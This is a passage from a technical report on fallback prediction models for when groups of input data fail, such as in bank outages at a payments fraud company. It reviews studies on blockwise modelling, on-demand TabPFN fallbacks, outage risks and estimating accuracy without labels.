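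Choosing patterns by their frequency multiplied by the estimated accuracy gain from a fallback worked considerably better than choosing by frequency alone, for the same number of models. This is because some common patterns reduced accuracy only slightly. Unlike the full optimisation, this rule did not account for one stored model standing in for another.

The hybrid may help more in real outages than it did in this test. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost drew each pattern's frequency uniformly at random between zero and a maximum, so the most common tenth of the patterns would cover only about 19% of requests. In the table above, a single pattern accounts for 72% of the affected requests.

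They also tested a way to handle several missing inputs with only one fallback model per input, each trained without that input. If three inputs are missing, the system runs the three models that each leave out one of them, fills in the other two missing inputs for each model, and averages the predictions. For the house-price data, training these eight models took about a minute, compared with more than half an hour for all 256.

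With three inputs missing, this method was on average 3.27% more accurate than a single tree with filled-in values over 15 data sets. A fallback for the exact pattern of missing inputs was 5.27% more accurate than the single tree, so this method achieved 62% of the exact fallback's average gain. Averaging several ordinary trees with filled-in values gained 1.98%, so averaging explains only part of this method's gain. This method did better than the exact fallback on five data sets, probably because averaging makes predictions steadier. On the car data set, however, it was 0.28% less accurate than the single tree, while the exact fallback was 17.55% more accurate.

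When two groups fail, a company with one fallback per group could do the same by running both fallbacks, each with default values for the other missing group, and averaging the results. But the advantage of this method over ordinary averaging slowly shrank as more inputs went missing, whereas exact fallbacks held up much better. The substitute may therefore do worst in the failures that are too rare to justify their own model.

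### Groups that disappear together

If several groups always fail together, they count as one group. A model that uses data from ten suppliers, which depend on three cloud providers, needs only six fallbacks for provider failures, though a supplier can still fail by itself.

Srinivasan, Currim and Ram (2025), in *A Reduced Modeling Approach for Making Predictions with Incomplete Data*, find such blocks automatically from gaps in the training data. Their method, blockwise reduced modelling, works as follows:

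1. Replace each value in the training data with 1 if it is missing and 0 if it is present.
2. Sort the rows into clusters with similar gaps. More clusters leave fewer gaps within each one, and the method stops adding clusters roughly where the improvement levels off.
3. In each cluster, drop every input that is missing in more than 5% of rows.
4. Add rows from other clusters that contain all the remaining inputs. A model that needs device data and payment history can also learn from rows that contain bank data.
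5. Fill in the few remaining gaps and train a model on each cluster.
6. Send each new case to the model whose inputs best match the ones that arrived.

The method found only a few patterns in each of three real data sets with 71 to 99 columns: 4 in medical records used to detect mild cognitive impairment, 12 in sensor data used to predict office workers' heart-rate variability, and 6 in a survey about COVID-19. The table gives results for models built from many decision trees. The fill-in column shows the fill-in method that worked best on each data set, and the last column shows the approach with one model per input.

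| Data set and measure | Blockwise models | Without the rows added in step 4 | Best fill-in method | One model per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive impairment (AUC) | 0.911 | 0.908 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| Heart-rate variability (root mean squared error) | 13.92 | 13.23 | 14.78 | 15.89 |
| COVID-19 (AUC) | 0.665 | 0.671 | 0.710 | 0.659 |

On two of the data sets, a few blockwise models predicted better than filling in the missing values. On the third, filling in was clearly better. Srinivasan and colleagues think this may be because inputs in different blocks were closely related. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost had also found that filling in works well when the remaining inputs predict the missing ones.

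The rows added in step 4 helped only on the medical data. Perhaps people with the same gaps in their data are alike in other ways, so adding different people makes the model fit the original group less well. If so, a fallback trained on all customers might also fit customers of the bank that failed poorly.

The method assumes that new cases have the same kinds of gaps as the training data. The fraud company's training data are complete, so the method would find only one pattern and build no fallbacks. The company's developers could instead cluster records of past supplier failures, then delete the corresponding columns from complete rows.

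Step 6 can also choose the wrong model. It measures the match as the number of inputs the case and the model share, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the bank data are missing, the three groups have equal numbers of inputs, and the company has only the main model and the history model. The main model scores 2/3 and the history model 1/2, so the system fills in the bank data and uses the main model. In the invented table, this gives 78% accuracy, compared with 82% for the history model. Choosing the model by held-out score would avoid this. Learned splitting, described in the section on bounds, also shares models between patterns, and it groups the patterns by loss.

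### Building a fallback on demand

Instead of choosing fallback models in advance, developers could train one when a failure occurs, but this has usually been too slow for live requests. In tests by Srinivasan and colleagues, training a model for each new case took more than 100 times as long as every other method except one that fills in each missing value several times.

Tabular foundation models may remove the need to store fallback models. TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on artificial tables, takes a company's training rows and a new case together and predicts the outcome without further training. To make a fallback without bank data, the server deletes the bank columns from both the training rows and the new case. Each fallback automatically uses the latest training rows.

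Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this for a different purpose. To explain another model's predictions, they had to estimate what that model would predict on average if only some of its inputs were known. They used TabPFN to estimate this for every combination of known inputs, either deleting the unknown columns from its training rows or keeping those rows complete and marking the unknown values as missing only in the new case. The table shows the mean squared difference between these estimates and the other model's predictions from complete data, so lower is better. The last column shows the results for random forests trained separately for each combination.

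| Data set (number of inputs) | TabPFN, columns deleted | TabPFN, missing only in the new case | Retrained random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (7) | 1.137 | 6.501 | 1.239 |
| Abalone (8) | 1.144 | 7.277 | 1.259 |
| Diabetes (10) | 0.125 | 0.449 | 0.143 |
| Wine (11) | 0.145 | 0.245 | 0.071 |
| Adult income (14) | 0.029 | 0.088 | 0.027 |

Deleting the columns was far better on every data set. Olsen and Christensen suggest that few of the artificial tables used to train TabPFN had whole columns missing. Blanking inputs in the training rows as well reduced the error on the eight-input abalone data to 1.175, nearly as low as with deletion. A server that passes an empty bank field to TabPFN could therefore make its predictions much worse, even though the model accepts missing values.

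TabPFN with deleted columns also did better than the retrained forests on the first three tests. On the wine data its error was about twice theirs, a larger gap than the slight disadvantage the paper describes. But the model being explained there was itself a random forest, so other forests may have been unusually good at approximating it. A test of fallbacks for fraud detection would measure errors against real outcomes, which none of these tests did.

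Cheng and colleagues, whose TabPFN results appeared earlier, filled in missing inputs and left the training rows complete, so the losses they measured don't show how well an on-demand fallback would perform. Their original study also found that TabPFN v2 was biased towards the more common outcome, which is a concern for fraud detection. A later version, *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2.5 in Open Environments*, rates the newer model as suitable for data with unequal classes.

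With 1,000 training rows and eight inputs, Olsen and Christensen needed 64 seconds on one graphics processor to predict 250 cases under all 254 patterns, about a quarter of a second per pattern. With 30,000 rows, each pattern took about 2.4 seconds for 162 cases. At that speed, developers could test all 1,022 fallbacks for ten groups in about 40 minutes, although a larger test set would take longer. They would then know in advance how well each fallback performs, without having to store it.

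These models are slower on large data sets. They avoid the work of training but must process the training rows to make a prediction, and part of this computation grows with the square of the number of rows (*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, 2026). TabPFN reduces the delay by processing the rows once and caching the results for later requests. Predictions then take less than a second on a single graphics processor, even with a million training rows, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026). That may still be too slow for some payments, such as an example from Polleti and colleagues in which the whole response has to arrive within 300 milliseconds.

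A cache built with the bank columns doesn't work without them, so the company needs a new one when those columns go missing. Until it is ready, the company would have to use default values or a stored fallback. It could prepare caches in advance, but each takes about 7 gigabytes with a million rows, and the model by default averages eight runs, each of which needs its own cache. The company could also use fewer training rows. At these sizes, processing a quarter of the rows would take about a sixteenth of the time but would probably reduce accuracy.

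Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a model that is more accurate than TabPFN-3 and accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 features. It takes up to twice as long as TabPFN-3 on large data sets, but a slightly less accurate variant is up to three times as fast as TabPFN-3. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on a benchmark that includes many difficult kinds of data, but carefully tuned conventional neural networks do better on large tables and when test cases come from a later period than the training data. Both conditions usually apply to a payments company, so a conventional network might predict better as the fallback for its most common failures.

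The company could store conventional fallbacks for those failures and build the others on demand. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost proposed this split in 2007, when building a model on demand meant training it from scratch.

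## When do these predictions fail in a real outage?

A fallback's held-out score and a main model's masking test both measure performance on past cases with one known group of features missing. In a real outage, the customers may be unusual, other inputs may also break, and the company may not notice for weeks. Some of these problems make both predictions less accurate, and a few harm the fallback more than the main model.

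### One bank's customers

Suppose the fallback without bank data is right on 86% of held-out payments. It relies on payment history, and one bank, which has 10% of the customers, serves many students whose histories are short. The fallback is right on 72.5% of payments from that bank's customers and 87.5% of everyone else's, which gives the overall 86% (0.1 × 72.5 + 0.9 × 87.5). If that bank's interface fails, only its customers' payments reach the fallback, so accuracy during the outage is 72.5% instead of the predicted 86%.

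The predicted drop is also wrong. Suppose the main model is right on 88% of all payments but only 80% of this bank's. Developers who compared the overall scores would expect to lose 2 points, but the company would lose 7.5.

Developers can avoid this mistake by scoring both models separately on each bank's customers. With 10,000 held-out payments, 1,000 come from this bank, and the margin of error for the fallback's accuracy on them is about 2.8 points. A bank with 0.5% of the customers has 50 payments, and the margin grows to about 12 points. A company that connects to thousands of banks would therefore have to pool those with similar customers. Polleti and colleagues expect some banks to be less reliable than others, and the company should start with the least reliable ones because their customers will reach the fallback most often.

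### Fraud that follows the outage

Fraudsters may notice that the bank data are down and send extra payments. In the earlier example of new and old accounts, the overall fraud rate is 20%, so the fallback predicts 0.2 for everyone. Suppose the extra payments raise the rate to 40% during the outage. The table gives the mean squared error of three models.

| Model and its prediction during the outage | Fraud rate stays at 20% | Fraud rate rises to 40% |
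|---|---|---|
| Main model that receives "not new" (0.1) | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Fallback trained on ordinary payments (0.2) | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Main model with an indicator, trained on outages that fraudsters exploited (0.4) | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The fallback's error is much higher than its held-out score of 0.16, even though it works as designed. The model with the indicator does better because it has learned that missing bank data are a sign of fraud. But in an outage that fraudsters don't notice, missing data aren't a sign of fraud, so this model does worse than the fallback.

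Experiments on decision trees show that a model can gain accuracy by learning from which values are missing. Ding and Simonoff (2010), in *An Investigation of Missing Data Methods for Classification Trees*, deleted values of the most important input from 36 real data sets and compared six ways to handle the gaps. When the chance of a gap depended on the outcome and both the training and test data had gaps, treating "missing" as a separate category worked best. In almost half of these cases, the resulting tree was more accurate than one that had the complete data. Logistic regression gave similar results.

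But the reasons for the gaps can change between training and use. Ding and Simonoff also tried to predict bankruptcy among North American companies from 1987 to 2005 using only which figures were missing from their financial statements. Until 2000, the gaps were no help. From 2001, missing figures for sales and retained earnings became weakly informative, with an AUC between 0.5 and 0.6, and a model trained on the 2000 data would have missed this change. Ding and Simonoff suggest that companies in trouble found it harder to report their finances after the Enron scandal brought closer scrutiny.

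The advantage of a separate category was also smaller when fewer than 20% of cases had gaps, probably because the model had too few examples to learn from. Outages are usually much rarer than that, and a company may have seen only one or two that fraudsters exploited.

### Damage to the remaining inputs

A fallback's score applies only when the inputs it uses are intact, but a single fault can damage several feature groups. For example, if the server looks up both the bank data and the payment history by customer number, an update that changes the format of those numbers would break both lookups. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of fault at a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If the software can't match users to their listening records, it fills in zero, and active users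 look as if they have stopped listening.

Switching to a fallback can increase the error when the remaining inputs are wrong. In the two-input example where *u* and *v* have a correlation of 0.8, suppose *v* is missing and *u* is stuck at 3. The main model, with 0 in place of *v*, always predicts 3 and has an error of 12.85. The fallback puts a weight of 1.8 on *u*, so it always predicts 5.4 and has an error of 33.01. A fallback makes up for the missing group by relying more on the others, so it is more sensitive to faults in them. The system should therefore check the groups that the fallback uses before it switches.

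### Missed failures and false alarms

A system may never switch to its fallback model if the failure looks like ordinary data. In 2024, Meta described checks on each feature's coverage (how often it has a value), distribution and freshness, and on whether it matches the training data. But Meta acknowledged that small losses in prediction quality are hard to distinguish from normal changes in traffic and can add up if nobody detects them.

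An improvement in data collection can also look like a failure. Zhou and colleagues worked with an American healthcare provider whose records showed that 40.5% of 121,329 adults had been vaccinated against COVID-19. The true figure for the region's adults was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, and the records didn't distinguish them from unvaccinated patients. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in the patients. A monitor might raise an alarm about the improved data, and a model trained on the old records might do worse on the new ones.

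Leest and colleagues propose monitoring what the software did as well as the values it produced. Their system records whether each lookup succeeded, how old the data were and which version of the code computed each feature, then compares these records with those from a normal period. In a simulation, they added five faults to twelve weeks of real subscription data. In week 6, the lookup of user profiles failed for a large share of users, but repairing it would have improved predictions very little. A change in how the software coded payment methods did more damage. An operator who responded to the failed lookup by switching to a fallback without profile data would have left the payment fault in place.

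Operators also have to decide how sure they need to be before they switch. If the group is healthy, switching costs the difference between the fallback and the intact main model, which is the unavoidable loss. If the group has failed, not switching costs the main model's excess loss (assuming that the fallback is the best model for the remaining inputs). Switching is therefore worthwhile if

probability that the group has failed > unavoidable loss / drop

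In the two-input example, the unavoidable loss is 0.36. If the suspected fault is *v* stuck at 3, the drop is 10, and operators should switch once the probability of that fault exceeds 3.6%. If the server would fill in 0 instead, the drop is 1 and the threshold rises to 36%. A company should therefore accept more false alarms about faults that would do great damage than about faults its main model handles well.

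### Old fallbacks and wrong thresholds

Suppose nobody retrains the fallback in the two-input example while the true weight on *u* rises from 1 to 1.5. The best prediction without *v* is now 2.3*u*, but the fallback still predicts 1.8*u*, so its error rises from 0.61 to 0.61 + 0.5² = 0.86. That is still lower than the error of 1.25 from a freshly retrained main model with 0 in place of *v*. The old fallback would be worse only if the weight had risen by more than 0.8. An old fallback can therefore still be useful, even though its original score is no longer accurate.

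Meta has an automatic check that could prevent this. It tests every new version of a model on held-out data before it serves live traffic. The check covers more than 90% of Meta's ad-ranking models and reduced corrupted versions by 74% in two years. A company could run its fallbacks through the same test whenever it retrains the main model.

The decision threshold may also need to change. In the two-input example, suppose investigators review every case with a prediction above 3. With both inputs, the main model flags 5.7% of cases. The fallback flags 4.8%, because its predictions vary less. With 0 in place of *v*, the main model flags only 0.13%.

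A masking test that used AUC would not reveal this problem. With *v* set to 0, the main model predicts *u*, and the fallback predicts 1.8*u*. Both rank the cases in the same order, so they have the same AUC. Developers should therefore also test the decisions the company will make.

The right threshold for the fallback depends on why the company chose 3. If it chose 3 to keep its investigators busy, it should lower the fallback's threshold to about 2.85, which again selects 5.7% of cases. If 3 is the point where an investigation pays for itself, the threshold should stay the same. The fallback's predictions are correct on average, so fewer cases are worth investigating when less is known about them.

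### Retraining during a long outage

If the main model keeps learning from live data, a long outage changes the model. Suppose *v* is 0 in every new case and the model learns by gradient descent. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its input, so the weight on *v* stays at 1 while the weight on *u* rises from 1 to 1.8. The model's error during the outage falls from 1.25 to 0.61, which equals the fallback's error.

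The model then does badly when *v* comes back, because it predicts 1.8*u* + *v* instead of *u* + *v*. Its error is 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89. Predictions are therefore worse than they were just before the outage ended, until the model relearns the old weights. A masking test of the original model would not measure the recovery during the outage or the new loss afterwards.

*Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how Meta's ad-ranking models, which train continually on newly logged data, respond when features disappear. It compared removing features from all requests at once with removing them from a share of requests that grows by 1 to 10 percentage points a day. In the gradual version, the models train on the same reduced data that they receive in live use.

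In a live experiment with 50 features, sudden removal lowered performance by 0.83% during the rollout, compared with 0.37% for gradual removal. The models needed 7 to 10 billion extra training examples to recover from sudden removal, but gradual removal caused no such delay. In simulations with several types of models and features, gradual removal roughly halved the daily increase in prediction error.

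Some of this advantage comes from the features still being available during removal. If removal proceeds at a steady rate, they are present for half of all requests on average, which could halve the loss even if the models learned nothing. But the models with gradual removal were about 0.3% ahead even when fewer than 10% of requests had the features. This suggests that gradual removal also helps the models adapt, although Di and colleagues give no margins of error. They warn that models may still need full retraining if they are very sensitive to a feature or combine it with others in complicated ways.

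Operators can't slow the sudden loss of data in an outage, but they can control how the data return. Meta's system can also introduce features gradually, and operators could restore bank data the same way while the main model relearns how to use them, though many requests would go without good data for a while. Operators could instead keep a copy of the main model from before the outage and use it again as soon as the data return, which works well if the outage was short. They can also leave the damaged rows out of training. Meta's 2024 account describes systems that automatically stop its models from learning from abnormal training data.

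### Estimating performance before the outcomes arrive

Operators may not be able to tell during an outage whether any of this is happening, because the true outcomes can take weeks to arrive. For example, a company may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it. Until then, operators can estimate performance from the model's own predictions or from past cases that resemble the current ones.

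The simplest estimate uses the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that 30% of the payments it scores at 0.3 turn out to be fraudulent. If the model labels a payment "fraud" when the probability *p* is above 0.5 and "genuine" otherwise, then

estimated accuracy = average of the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*

For four payments with fraud probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the estimated accuracy is (0.95 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8)/4, or about 84%. Adding up the probabilities of the payments that the model labels "fraud" gives the expected number of true frauds among them, so operators can also estimate precision.

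Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, show how to calculate confidence intervals for the accuracy estimate. In their simulations, this estimate often beat more complicated methods, but the best method depended heavily on the case. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that such estimates often work poorly for medical images when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Fraud data has the same imbalance.

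Operators can instead reweight past cases to resemble the current ones. Each past case gets the weight

share of current cases with these inputs / share of past cases with these inputs

In the example of the bank with 10% of the customers, all current cases come from that bank, so its past payments get a weight of 10 and all others get 0. The estimated accuracy of the fallback is then 72.5%, which is correct. With many inputs, developers can't count every combination, so they train a classifier to distinguish past cases from current ones and calculate the weights from its probabilities.

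Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*. They use the weighted past cases to recalibrate the model's probabilities for the current population, then average the resulting confidence. For accuracy, they prove that the estimate is off by at most the remaining calibration error.

The test covered 959 combinations of models and US census data, with models trained on 2015 data and their performance estimated for 2017 and 2018. Errors are in units of the random variation expected between samples of 2,000 people. For accuracy, the combined method had an average error of 0.97, compared with 1.04 for reweighting, 1.08 for calibrated confidence and 1.62 for assuming that nothing had changed. Random variation alone would give about 0.8, so there was little room for improvement. But the census data changed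 gradually, and no inputs failed.

### Why a fallback is easier to assess

These methods assume that the same inputs imply the same chance of fraud as before. A bank outage breaks this assumption for a main model with fill-in values, but doesn't by itself break it for the fallback, because the device data and the payment history still mean the same thing.

In the example of new and old accounts, the main model normally gives half of all payments a 0.3 probability of fraud and the other half 0.1. It labels them all "genuine", and both its estimated and its actual accuracy are 80%. When the server fills in "not new" for every account, the model gives every payment a probability of 0.1, so its estimated accuracy rises to 90% while its actual accuracy stays at 80%. Reweighting also overestimates accuracy, because it compares the current payments with past ones from accounts that really were old.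 An operator who relied on either estimate would conclude that the outage had improved the model. The fallback gives every payment a probability of 0.2, so its estimated accuracy is 80%, which is correct.

Leest and colleagues found the same problem with real subscription data. They simulated a change in users' behaviour, a failed lookup that filled in zeros for half the users, and both together. They then estimated the model's F1, which combines precision and recall. The table shows the average error of each estimate in points out of 100. The last column is for a method that assumes the recorded inputs have changed but the users have not.

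| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Reweight past cases | Assume only the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Failed lookup | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Reweighting was nearly perfect when the users changed, but worse than doing nothing when the lookup failed. Leest and colleagues handle both changes by reproducing the fault in past cases, as in a masking test, and then reweighting those cases using only the inputs the fault didn't affect. The next table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing.

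| Data | Assume no change | Reweight only | Reproduce the fault only | Reproduce the fault and reweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark data sets | 3.38 | 2.55 | 2.69 | 1.70 |
| Music subscriptions | 13.45 | 4.87 | 12.32 | 2.95 |
| Loan defaults | 6.71 | 1.80 | 5.60 | 1.46 |

Reproducing the fault amounts to running a masking test on older data. On the subscription data, this test was off by more than 12 points because the users had since changed. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on an old masking test during an outage unless they reweight it to match current customers.

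Operators can use this method to estimate the performance of either kind of model, but they have to know what the fault did to the main model's inputs. When Leest and colleagues simulated four faults at once, the estimates were less accurate when the system had identified fewer of the faults. For a fallback that doesn't use the damaged inputs, operators don't need to know what the fault did and only have to reweight.

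A main model with missing-input indicators can have the same advantage. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a model's inputs include indicators of which values are missing, a change in how often values are missing doesn't alter the relation between those inputs and the outcome. This holds if the gaps are random or depend only on inputs that are always present. The past data must also include similar gaps, which developers can create by blanking out values.

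### When the same inputs could mean two different fraud rates

Neither method can detect every change, even when applied to a fallback model. In the subscription example, the estimates did not show a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left nearly doubled from the week before. A surge of fraud during an outage could go undetected in the same way.

Suppose a fallback uses only whether the customer's device is familiar. Half of all payments normally come from unfamiliar devices, and 30% of those are fraudulent, compared with 10% of payments from familiar devices. During an outage, the share from unfamiliar devices rises to 60%. If both honest and dishonest customers are using new devices more often, the two fraud rates stay the same, and the overall fraud rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%.

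But the increase could also come from extra fraudsters who behave like the usual ones. Normally, 75% of frauds and about 44% of genuine payments come from unfamiliar devices. For that share to reach 60% across all payments, 52% of payments would have to be fraudulent. The fallback's inputs look identical whether customers have changed devices or more fraudsters have arrived. Because it labels every payment "genuine", its accuracy would be 78% in the first case and 48% in the second.

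*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that this limit is general. A method that is always right when only the mix of inputs has changed will be wrong when the mix of outcomes has changed, and vice versa. Operators therefore need to observe some outcomes. If the company investigated a random sample of 200 payments during the outage, the margin of error for the fraud rate would be about 7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 22% from 52%.
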